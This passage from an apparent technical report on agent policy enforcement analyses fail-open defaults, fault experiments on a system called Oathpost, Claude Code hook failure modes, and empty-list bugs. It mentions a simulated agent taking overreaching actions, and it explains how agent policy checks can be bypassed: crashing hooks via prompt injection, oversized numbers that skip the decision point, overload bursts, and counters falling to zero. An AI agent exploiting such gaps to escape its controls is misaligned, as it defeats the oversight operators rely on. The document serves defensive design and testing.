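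Each role, the identity under which an agent acts, has two settings. The mode determines what happens to a call that the policy forbids: `enforce` blocks it, while `observe` records the violation and lets the call run. The fail mode determines what the client does when it gets no decision. Under `closed`, it refuses the call. Under `open_with_alert`, it runs the call after writing a "gap marker" to disk, a record that the call ran without a decision. For a call that the policy forbids, the common combinations work like this:

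| Mode | Fail mode | Decision point working | Decision point down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `enforce` | `closed` | Refused | Refused |
| `enforce` | `open_with_alert` | Refused | Runs, with a gap marker |
| `observe` | `open_with_alert` | Runs, recorded as a violation | Runs, with a gap marker |

Oathpost's default fail mode is `open_with_alert`, so if an administrator sets a role to `enforce` and leaves out the fail mode, the policy stops being enforced during an outage. The documentation recommends `closed` for every enforcing role, but administrators have to set it themselves.

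A busy decision point can have the same effect as a broken one. Each worker process accepts at most 64 requests at once and answers any further request with a 503. The client treats this as an outage and retries up to twice. If the retries also fail, an enforcing role with the default fail mode runs the call, so a large enough burst of calls could let some forbidden calls through.

### What the fault experiment found

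Shaw ran 70 tests of 75 seconds each, at about 30 requests per second. Five had no fault, and the other 65 covered 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed or frozen database, a slow network, full storage and a killed decision point. Most faults lasted 20 seconds. After each test, a separate checker compared the answers clients received with the records in the database.

Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received a 503 and 1,668 received no answer. The checker found no decision without a record, no request with two records and no record without a request.

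A checker that never finds anything might be broken, so Shaw also tested a weakened setup in which the database confirmed each write before saving it to disk. Crashing that database erased seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one loss in each of five runs. Oathpost's own integrity check missed every loss. Each record contains a hash, a kind of fingerprint, that depends on the record before it, so changing an old record breaks the chain. The check missed these losses because removing the newest records shortens the chain without breaking it.

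The records also don't show which calls ran. The database contained decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client library's two-second deadline, when a real client would already have applied its fail mode. For a `closed` role, the recorded decision can therefore be ALLOW for a call that the client refused.

To see what applications actually did, Shaw made 17,810 calls through the client library in 20 further runs. Five runs had no fault, and every call in them ran with a recorded decision. In the others, Shaw killed one service partway through:

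| Service killed | Enforcing role, `closed`: calls refused | Observing role, `open_with_alert`: calls run with a gap marker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database | 199 of 2,183 | 62 of 1,888 |
| Decision point | 60 of 1,857 | 41 of 1,770 |
| Redis, which stores counters | 105 of 2,123 | 65 of 1,989 |

No call by the enforcing role ran without a recorded ALLOW. This result holds only for roles set to `closed`. Shaw didn't test an enforcing role with the shipped default, but the gap markers suggest that the client would run that role's unanswered calls too.

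The zero also comes from tests on a single laptop with one fault at a time, and Shaw built both Oathpost and the checker. The enforcing role made only permitted calls, so no test combined a fault with a call the policy would have refused. This gap probably matters little, because under `closed` the client should refuse an unanswered call whatever the policy says. The experiment is good evidence that the design works as intended, but it doesn't measure the failure rate in real deployments.

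Oathpost records every decision before answering, which limits its speed. One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second, though the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions. The limit applies to each customer separately, because Oathpost adds records to a customer's chain one at a time.

A slow database was almost as disruptive as an unavailable one. When Shaw added a 50-millisecond delay in each direction, only 173 of the enforcing role's 1,415 requests during the fault got a decision. A `closed` role would have lost about seven in eight of its calls, although nothing had crashed. An operator who has experienced this has an obvious reason to switch to `open_with_alert`.

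### Counters that fall back to zero

Some rules depend on what an agent has already done, which Oathpost tracks with counters in Redis, an in-memory data store. If Redis is down, the decision point refuses calls from roles that are both `enforce` and `closed`. For all other roles, it treats the counters as zero and decides on that basis.

Suppose a support agent may issue 20 refunds an hour and has already issued 20. Redis crashes, the count becomes zero, and the twenty-first refund goes through if no other rule blocks it. The policy is complete, but the attribute its rule tests is missing, as in the `share_file` examples. Zero is an especially bad substitute because it is also the normal count before an agent's first refund of the day. Cedar at least reports an error when an attribute is missing.

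This failure can also bypass the fail mode. The decision point returns an ordinary ALLOW, so if the answer arrives in time, nothing prompts the client to write a gap marker. In Shaw's tests, most of these answers were late because the decision point waited a second for each Redis operation. If Redis failed faster, the client would be less likely to detect the failure.

Oathpost records the affected rules as "not evaluated" instead of passed, but gives them the status `NOT_APPLICABLE` rather than a separate one like ACAL's Indeterminate. An auditor who searches by status alone could therefore mistake them for rules that didn't cover the call.

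### Which hook failures block a call in Claude Code

A company can connect its own policy check to Claude Code through a `PreToolUse` hook, which may be a script, a web service or an MCP tool. Anthropic's documentation gives these results:

| What the hook does | Default result | With `onFailure: "block"` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exits with code 0 and prints nothing | Call continues | Call continues |
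| Exits with code 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exits with any other code and prints no decision | Call continues | Blocked |
| Can't start | Call continues | Blocked |
| Times out | Call continues | Blocked |
| Web service is unreachable or returns an error status | Call continues | Blocked |
| MCP tool returns an error or its server isn't connected | Call continues | Setting not available |

A call that continues still has to pass the normal permission checks, but in `bypassPermissions` mode the hook may have been the only real check.

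A Python script that crashes returns exit code 1, the usual Unix code for failure. If a policy script can't handle an unusual argument, it crashes and the call continues. An attacker who can influence the argument through prompt injection might cause this crash.

Whether a wrong file name blocks the call depends on which program runs the script. Python exits with code 2 if it can't find the script, which blocks the call, while Node exits with 1, which doesn't. A policy server that returns "403 Forbidden" doesn't block the call either, because Claude Code treats that status as a failed hook. To block the call, the server has to return a success status and put the denial in the body of its reply.

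A July 2025 copy of Anthropic's documentation already describes exit codes other than 0 and 2 as non-blocking. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic added the `onFailure` setting for scripts and web services, but a hook that leaves it out still fails open in most cases. Failing open is reasonable for a hook that formats code or sends a notification, but it is a poor default for one that enforces a policy. Claude Code cannot distinguish between the two unless the author sets `onFailure`.

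There are several exceptions:

- A callback, which is a hook written as a function in a program that uses the Agent SDK, blocks the call if it times out. For other failures, the developer has had to set `onFailure: "block"`, available since 3 November.
- Since 14 October, Claude Code has refused an action that a plugin's hook could block if it can't pass the action to the hook or get an answer back.
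- On Windows without Git Bash, a failed script can block the call even if `onFailure` is missing. Anthropic warns that this stops once someone installs Git for Windows, so installing an unrelated program can turn a fail-closed hook into a fail-open one.

Anthropic made a similar change to auto mode on 6 November. For some users who have turned off telemetry or feature flags, Claude Code now asks about or denies a call that the server can't check, instead of falling back to a built-in classifier.

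### A third verdict: unevaluated

Whatever happens to an unanswered call, someone may later want to know how often the agent followed its policy. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that a check with no answer needs a third verdict, "unevaluated", which counts as neither compliance nor a violation.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, and the check approves 80, finds violations in 10 and crashes on the other 10. Counting the crashes as compliant gives a compliance rate of 90%, and counting them as violations gives 80%. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave the crashes out, which gives 80 out of 90, or about 89%.

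Leaving out the unevaluated calls is fair only if the check fails at random. If it crashes mostly on unusual calls, and those calls break the rules more often, 89% is too high. Bhardwaj and colleagues faced a related problem in their experiments when one model gave unusable responses in 1,365 of 2,000 tasks. They warn that the remaining 635 may be unrepresentative, since a model that returns nothing would plausibly have failed the task. A report should therefore include the number of unevaluated calls alongside the rate. In the example, it could also give the range for the true rate, which is 80% to 90%.

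The software also has to detect when it couldn't evaluate a rule. In an earlier version of the library that Bhardwaj and colleagues describe, two components stored the same attribute in different formats. A rule about personal data worked during enforcement, but during measurement it couldn't find the attribute and evaluated to false without raising an error. The result therefore wasn't marked as unevaluated, and the compliance rate was wrong.

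When several rules apply to a call, it may be possible to evaluate only some of them. *AgentEval* (2026), which describes a system for assessing agents, has a sensible way to combine the results. An established violation counts even if an unrelated fact is missing, a pass requires every obligation to be met, and any other result is unknown. A decision point could do the same, refusing a call that breaks one rule even if it can't evaluate the others, and using the fail mode only when the combined result is unknown.

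### Availability, safety and actions that can't be undone

Refusing every unanswered call can stop useful work, while running every one can cause harm. Let p be the share of unanswered calls that the policy would have refused, H the average harm from running one of those, and D the average cost of refusing a legitimate call. Failing closed is better when

pH > (1 − p)D.

H depends heavily on whether someone can undo the action. After seeing the alert, a developer can restore a file that an agent edited under version control, but can't take back customer records that it emailed to a stranger. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly distinguish blocking an action from letting it run but withholding its result, and only blocking protects against an irreversible action.

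D is often small for an agent because it can try again later. In Shaw's tests, service typically returned within about a second after a fault ended. D is larger when the delay itself does lasting damage, for example if the agent's job is to shut down overheating equipment. p may be much higher during an outage than in normal use, because an attacker who can crash or overload the check can choose when to do it.

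Dividing tools into those that read and those that write is too crude. Reading a password file changes nothing on the disk, but if the password then reaches an outside server, nobody can take it back.

Oathpost sets the fail mode per role, so an agent that searches public documentation and issues refunds under one role has the same setting for both. Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, which sets it for each class of tool. If Tracekit's signing service is unreachable, it blocks tools in classes marked closed and lets those in open classes run, recording the gap afterwards. An Oathpost customer could get much the same result by giving the agent separate roles for searches and refunds and setting the refund role to `closed`.

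## What the cases share, where they differ, and what follows for agent policies

The table below compares the omissions from the earlier systems and adds a flaw in OpenClaw's Microsoft Teams plugin. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34506* (2026), unauthorised senders could bypass the sender check in versions before 2026.3.8 if `groupAllowFrom` was empty and the operator had set an allowlist of teams or channels.

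| Case | What is absent | Grants or narrows | What happens | Documented or bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows | The access list | Narrows | Everyone has access | Documented |
| Windows | Every entry in the access list | Narrows | Nobody has access | Documented |
| Cisco IOS | The access list, or every entry in it | Narrows | All traffic passes | Documented |
| AWS Amplify | The condition in a role's trust policy | Narrows | Anyone could take on the role | Bug |
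| GitHub Actions on AWS | The subject condition | Narrows | Jobs from any repository can take on the role | Documented; AWS now rejects new policies like this |
| Kubernetes roles | `resourceNames`, or every entry in it | Narrows | Access to every object of that kind | Documented |
| Kubernetes network policies | Any policy for the pod | Narrows | All connections allowed | Documented |
| Kubernetes network policies | Every rule in `ingress` | Grants | No incoming connections | Documented |
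| Kubernetes webhooks | `failurePolicy` | Neither | An unanswered check rejects the change (v1) or lets it through (v1beta1) | Documented |
| Istio | `rules` in an ALLOW policy | Grants | The policy allows nothing | Documented |
| Cedar | An attribute that a forbid policy reads | Narrows | Cedar ignores the policy | Documented |
| Rego | An attribute that a deny rule tests | Narrows | The rule doesn't apply | Documented |
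| Claude Code's sandbox | Every entry in `allowedDomains` | Narrows | Commands could reach the whole internet | Bug |
| OpenClaw, Synology Chat | `allowedUserIds`, or every entry in it | Grants | Every sender got in | Bug |
| OpenClaw, BlueBubbles | `allowFrom`, or every entry in it | Grants | Unknown senders got in | Bug |
| OpenClaw, Tlon | Every entry in the stored `dmAllowlist` | Grants | Removed contacts got back in | Bug |
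| OpenClaw, Microsoft Teams | Every entry in `groupAllowFrom` | Grants | Unauthorised senders got in | Bug |
| Claude Code subagents | `tools` | Narrows | The subagent inherits every available tool | Documented |
| Claude Code's server list | Every entry in `allowedMcpServers` | Narrows | Nearly all servers blocked | Documented |
| Cline's server list | Every entry in `allowedMCPServers` | Narrows | Any local server allowed | Documented |
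| Microsoft's toolkit | Every entry in `allowed_tools` | Narrows | Every tool permitted | Documented |
| Microsoft's toolkit | `defaults` in a subfolder's file | Narrows | The main file's default deny lapses | Follows from the draft specification |
| Oathpost | An enforcing role's fail mode | Neither | Unanswered calls run, with an alert | Documented |
| Claude Code hooks | `onFailure` | Neither | Most calls continue after the hook fails | Documented |

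Most of these cases are here because someone found the behaviour harmful or surprising, so the counts in the table don't show how common each outcome is elsewhere.

### What default deny leaves open

Cisco's access lists, IAM, Kubernetes roles and Cedar all deny requests that no rule covers, but each also has a case where leaving something out let more requests through.

A permission with a limit allows only the requests that it covers and that satisfy the limit. If the policy's author leaves out the limit and the software reads that as "no limit", the policy allows every request the permission covers. Default deny refuses only requests the permission doesn't cover, so it doesn't block the ones the limit would have excluded.

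The damage therefore depends on how much larger G is than G ∩ N. For Amplify's roles, G was everyone in the world. For a subagent without a `tools` field, it is every tool available to subagents in that session. A policy that starts from a small grant exposes less when a limit disappears, which is a good reason to avoid granting access to everyone and then adding a condition.

### Two readings of an empty list

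In 12 rows of the table, a list was empty. The empty list denied access in three of them and allowed it in nine, but in five of those nine the developers had intended to deny it. Those five are bugs, and the only other bug in the table is Amplify.

The two readings probably arise because a programmer adding an optional check asks whether there is a list to compare against, while an administrator removing the last name is thinking about who is still on it. In all four OpenClaw flaws, the list was supposed to grant access, but the code treated it as an optional limit.

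### How agents differ from earlier systems

An agent can gain new abilities without anyone editing its policy, for example when somebody connects an MCP server and the server's tools become available. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that an engineer can list everything an ordinary service may do by reading its code, whereas a model picks an agent's actions as it runs. A list of prohibitions therefore covers only the tools its writers anticipated.

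Oswal and Cadeddu describe a system that refuses any type of action nobody has defined, and records the attempt so that an operator can decide whether to define it. The system keeps one record per type of action, because a refused agent tends to retry and could otherwise fill the table. It stores the names of the arguments but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that builds such systems, and they acknowledge that failing closed causes refusals during an outage. They don't measure the design's results.

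Agents also choose which arguments to send, so an attribute may be missing because the model left it out, either on its own or under an attacker's influence. Partly for this reason, AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes a way for an argument to bypass Oathpost's policy check. Oathpost can intercept a call in the agent's own code, in front of an MCP server, on the network, or in a coding agent's hook. Shaw sent the same test calls through all four. In one example, the policy limited a search to 100 results and the call requested 10³⁰. Three of the interception points sent the call to the decision point, which refused it. The hook couldn't convert so large a number, so it never sent the call to the decision point. If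 the session was fail-closed, the hook refused the call but left no decision record. If it was fail-open, which is Oathpost's default, the hook let the call through and only incremented a counter.

The fault affected whole numbers of 2⁵³ or more, so an agent could trigger the fail-open path just by writing a large number. Five of 1,360 automatically generated test cases revealed the fault, which Oathpost's handwritten cases had missed.

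Shaw also made the interception code drop arguments on purpose. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, and only a comparison of the recorded requests revealed the loss. A test suite that checks only whether calls end in "allow" or "deny" would have missed 45% of these faults.

### Policies written by language models

Models increasingly write the policies too. AgentCore, for example, turns plain English into Cedar. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested how well Claude translates 372 written access requirements into Rego. They compared two methods:

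- A single prompt that gave Claude the requirement and asked for a valid Rego policy with default deny.
- A pipeline that first extracts the subject, action, resource and conditions, then checks them against the organisation's list of valid terms. Claude writes the policy from these, and the pipeline returns any errors to Claude for correction.

A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse. The single prompt produced a correct policy for 15.3% of the requirements and the pipeline for 50.3%. Most of that gap arose because the single prompt returned no policy for 295 requirements. On the 77 that both methods attempted, the single prompt was correct for 74.0% and the pipeline for 90.9%.

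Eight of those 77 requirements were prohibitions. With the single prompt, only three of the eight policies had an active deny rule, against seven with the pipeline. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy treat the other five as security failures that don't prohibit the action. That is not quite right for a policy on its own. Suppose the requirement is that nurses may not change prescriptions, and Claude writes only this:

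```
default allow := false
```

The policy refuses every request, including a nurse's attempt to change a prescription. The study's tests support this reading, because 74 of the 77 single-prompt policies refused the request they should refuse. At least two of the five policies without a deny rule must be among those 74.

The missing rule becomes a real defect when the policy is combined with others. If another team's file lets nurses edit all patient records, no rule excludes prescriptions. Even an active deny rule works only if something uses it. In Rego, `deny` is just a name, and an application that queries only `allow` gets the same result with or without a separate `deny` rule. The figure of three in eight is therefore better evidence that intended rules were lost than that access was left open.

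Dropped conditions are more worrying, because they widen access immediately. Five requirements limited people to their own records or something similar, and with the single prompt, Claude left out that limit in three of them. Nine requirements applied only to items with a certain status, such as "pending", and Claude left out that limit in four. A patient who should see only their own records could then see everyone's. All 77 single-prompt policies had the correct default, as Claude was instructed, but default deny doesn't protect against missing conditions.

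These samples are very small. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also admit that their check for roles looks for particular text and misses some correct policies. If the other checks work the same way, a correct policy that uses an unexpected field name for ownership would count as a failure. The pipeline kept every ownership and status condition, but its designers had added checks for those two kinds, so it might do worse with other conditions, such as limits to office hours.

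*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) deals with omissions before the model writes the policy. If the requirements list some permitted cases but leave unclear whether the list is complete, the system prompts a reviewer to decide. The final policy must refuse everything outside a complete list, but if the list is incomplete, only the stated prohibitions limit what the policy may allow. The system turns the approved answers into lower and upper limits on what the policy may allow, and Cedar's analysis tools check every candidate policy against both.

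When a policy allows too much, the model gets a specific request as a counterexample. Vatsa and colleagues demonstrated this with a music-sharing app by deleting a rule against downloading unreleased tracks, and the tool returned a request in which a producer downloads one.

On 200 requirements with known correct policies, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases (89%), against 132 (66%) for the same model without these steps. Another 19 policies passed their checks but were wrong because the approved target was wrong. In 17 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies, so most of the remaining mistakes were too permissive. AutoCedar also sets no maximum for actions that the requirements never mention, so if the model adds a permission for one, no check against the target will reject it.

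### A design that drops unclassified fields

A policy check has to see some of a call's arguments, and it often writes them to a permanent log. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, describe a system that decides field by field what may leave the agent's process:

- Fields that rules need and that don't identify anyone go out unchanged.
- Fields that rules need but that do identify someone go out in reduced form. For an email recipient, only the domain leaves.
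- Fields that no rule needs, such as an email's subject line, stay inside.

By default, the system drops any field that nobody has classified. If a definition names a reduction that the software doesn't have, the system withholds the field instead of trying a similar reduction. The server also rejects any request that contains an unknown top-level key.

The client computes a fingerprint of the complete arguments before it removes anything, so an auditor with a copy of the original arguments can still confirm that they match the log. Since the fingerprint doesn't depend on how fields are classified, an organisation can reclassify a field later without invalidating old records.

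Default deny doesn't prevent unwanted disclosure, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out. If an administrator reclassifies the subject line so that it goes out unchanged, every later email adds its subject to a log that nobody can edit. No call fails, so nothing alerts anyone. A customer can set a cap that stops the server from widening disclosure, but the cap is itself a narrowing field whose absence means "no limit".

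Dropping an unclassified field protects privacy, but it can weaken the policy. Suppose a company using the system writes a Cedar policy that forbids emails with "confidential" in the subject, but forgets to classify the subject field. The system drops the field, the policy raises an error, and Cedar ignores the policy, so it doesn't block the email. The system partly guards against this by generating the Cedar schema from the same declaration as the classification. If someone runs the validator, it should reject a rule about a field that isn't in the schema.

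The reductions have the same weakness. A recipient without an "@" reduces to an empty domain. The allowlist check rejects the email because no allowlist contains an empty domain, but a rule that blocks particular domains would let it through.

The system's reference policies release 11 of 19 fields unchanged, release six in reduced form and withhold two. Oswal and Cadeddu give no evidence from other organisations' policies, and the system runs only in a few private pilots. They do report failures, including an early version that was supposed to remove identifiers from file paths but left `patient-record-778812` intact because the number was part of a longer name. The developers then removed the last part of every path, so rules can no longer test file names.

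### Making the author choose

A policy format can make the limit a required field, so that a rule without one fails to load. AWS does this for the shared login services on its list, and Kubernetes did it for `sideEffects`. No experiment compares required fields with optional ones, but required fields should be safer. If the author forgets the field or other software drops it, the file fails to load instead of granting more access. This works only if the agent's request is denied when the file fails to load.

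Requiring a field breaks old files and makes every policy longer. People who don't understand the field may fill in a wildcard to make the error go away, and AWS's own setup form fills in wildcards for the repository and branch. The requirement is worthwhile mainly where the underlying grant is broad, as it is for websites, message recipients, spending, and the tools of a subagent that runs without permission prompts.

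If the format requires the field, it also needs a way to write "everything". A separate word is better than an empty list:

| What the author writes | Result |
| --- | --- |
| No `allowedDomains` field | The file doesn't load |
| `allowedDomains: null` | The file doesn't load |
| `allowedDomains: []` | No domain allowed |
| `allowedDomains: all` | Every domain allowed |

Modal already requires a wildcard to allow all traffic, and SecureAuth's "Allow all" rule makes the starting permission visible. Writing `all` in place of the list is a little safer than putting `"*"` inside it, because wildcards already have several meanings and a reader could miss one among 50 entries. Requiring the word takes policy authors almost no effort, and it won't stop those who want broad access, as `Bash(python:*)` and the grants to every Google account show. But a reviewer can search for `all`, and can't search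 for a missing line.

Making some fields required doesn't catch misspelt optional ones. Microsoft's toolkit ignores `allowed_tool` and permits every tool, and Claude Code ignores `disallowed_tools` in a subagent file. Rejecting unknown field names would catch both mistakes, and rejecting duplicate names would have caught the lost subject condition in the British government's Terraform file. The evidence for these failures is good because each follows directly from the software's documented behaviour.

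Older software that ignores unknown field names can read newer policies, but it silently fails to enforce any restrictions in the new fields. A version number in the file avoids this problem because older software can reject policy versions it doesn't support. Organisations then have to upgrade the software before they use new fields.

### Merging without losing the difference

One merge order would prevent both the Tlon flaw and the lost default deny in Microsoft's draft. For each field, the software should:

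1. Use the value in the more specific file if its author wrote one, even if it is empty.
2. Otherwise use the value in the more general file.
3. Apply the built-in default only if neither file has a value.

This order fails if a tool such as Go's `omitempty` has already erased the difference between missing and empty fields. A format for single-file policies can avoid the problem by making both mean "nothing allowed". This is harder for files that inherit from others, because a missing field has to mean "same as the parent". They could use an explicit word such as `inherit` instead, which adds a line per field.

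This merge lets a specific file replace the parent's value with a broader one. An organisation that wants a firm upper limit needs a separate rule that other files can't override.

### When a deny rule can't be evaluated

The Cedar and SecureAuth examples are strong reasons to refuse a call when a deny rule raises an error. Refusing the call would have prevented the public link in the `share_file` example without making mistakes in permit policies more harmful.

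One badly written prohibition can then block unrelated tools, so it also helps to prevent the errors in advance. Vatsa and colleagues use Cedar's analysis tools to confirm that a finished policy raises no error on any request for the action types it covers. This check applies only to calls that match the schema, so an engine still needs a safe response to calls that don't.

As a further precaution, Oathpost requires its two engines to agree. Shaw tested this check by making small changes to the engines' code. Of the altered versions that loaded, 66% made the engines disagree on at least one test case. Another 25% passed every test, although some of those changes may not have affected the engine's behaviour. But when the engines disagree, the result is "no decision", which sends the call to the fail mode. The fail mode runs the call by default, so detecting a fault does not stop the call unless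 that setting is changed.

### Showing the policy's effect before it applies

Among these choices, showing people what a policy does has the best experimental support. The *Multiview* experiment on access repairs is the strongest evidence, and the Windows permission studies also support this choice.

For agents, a useful preview would resolve all the settings files and list examples of what the agent could do. If deleting a line would give the agent access to 40 more tools, the editor could list them before the user saves the change. AWS already checks policies generated from plain English for overly permissive rules before enforcing them. A preview would need informative examples and would have to include every layer that affects the result, such as the permission mode and other people's settings files.

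A rule that users can see clearly may still not protect them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, described in plain language. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent still carried out 148 of the 245 overreaching actions this group faced, or about 60%. People had personally approved 133 of those, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

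The group with standing rules approved overreaching actions at a higher rate than any other group. Yan's analysis of the rules was exploratory, and a simulated day has no real consequences. Still, a clear policy made up mostly of "ask" rules leaves the outcome to people's approvals, and people approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A preview will probably help more if it steers people towards a definite rule for the riskiest actions.

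### Testing that removal never widens access

Two tests are useful here. One removes facts from a request, and the other removes fields from a policy.

Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, built a tool that tests requests to check whether a policy is "resistant", meaning that hiding a fact never gains access. This is close to what Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call safe. In their example, people of a certain nationality may not review some documents. One policy refuses Austrians and allows everyone else. It isn't resistant, because a person with French and Austrian citizenship can gain access by hiding the Austrian one. Another policy, which allows French citizens and refuses everyone else, is resistant because hiding a citizenship never helps.

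The tool first searches for a counterexample and then tries to construct a formal proof. Any answer it gives is correct, but it sometimes finds neither a counterexample nor a proof. An inconclusive result can also undermine the guarantee if the enforcement code treats "possibly allow" as "allow".

To test a policy file, let A(P) be the set of requests that policy P allows, and P − f the same policy without field f. The test is whether

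A(P − f) ⊆ A(P).

A developer can automate this test by deleting each field in turn, then replacing each list with `[]` and with null. Fields that narrow access will fail in any format that treats a missing field as "no limit". They pass if the format requires them, because a file without the field doesn't load and so allows nothing. The test doesn't make sense for whole deny rules, since removing a prohibition is supposed to widen access.

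For Cedar, the analysis tools can compare the two versions over all possible requests that fit the schema. For other formats, the test covers only the requests in its sample. Generated cases are worth including because handwritten ones share their author's assumptions. Handwritten tests missed the hook's problem with large numbers, and whoever wrote the BlueBubbles tests had recorded "empty allowFrom = allow all" as a fact.

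### The case for permissive defaults

Supporters of permissive defaults reasonably argue that people won't adopt a tool that breaks their agents on the first day, and that a check protects nothing if nobody installs it.

Strict policies can also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway that refuses any tool missing from its policy and treats an empty list of web addresses as "none". On a set of banking tasks, the gateway allowed payments only to known payees. Without any attack, task success fell from 100% to 80% for both models tested. A single legitimate payment to a new payee caused the drop, which implies that there were only five tasks, so the 20-point figure is very imprecise. The gateway blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, but none of the attacks had succeeded without it either, so the strict list showed little security benefit on this test.

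Companies can adopt restrictions gradually without making a missing field mean "allow". In AgentCore, each policy is either `ACTIVE` or `LOG_ONLY`, as AWS explains. The engine evaluates both kinds on every request, enforces only the active ones, and reports what the others would have done. A policy with no mode specified is active. A company can therefore try a new restriction while its existing ones stay in force, and anyone who reads the policy can see that it is on trial. Customers can also put a whole policy engine in log-only mode, which is simpler but suspends enforcement of every policy in it. Oathpost's observe mode and AIP's monitor mode serve the same purpose.

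Cedar's permit policies are additive, so adding a narrower one does not restrict what a broader one allows. Suppose a company has an active policy that permits all refunds and tests a log-only policy that permits refunds under $500. If it later activates the narrower policy without removing the broader one, refunds of $500 or more still go through.

Observation also has limits. If an agent is never refused during the trial, nobody learns how it would respond to a refusal. Rare but legitimate actions, such as the first payment to a new supplier, may not occur in that month. Somebody also has to end the trial, or the policy will never block anything. An end date in the policy would help, as long as someone is available to handle refusals on the day enforcement starts.
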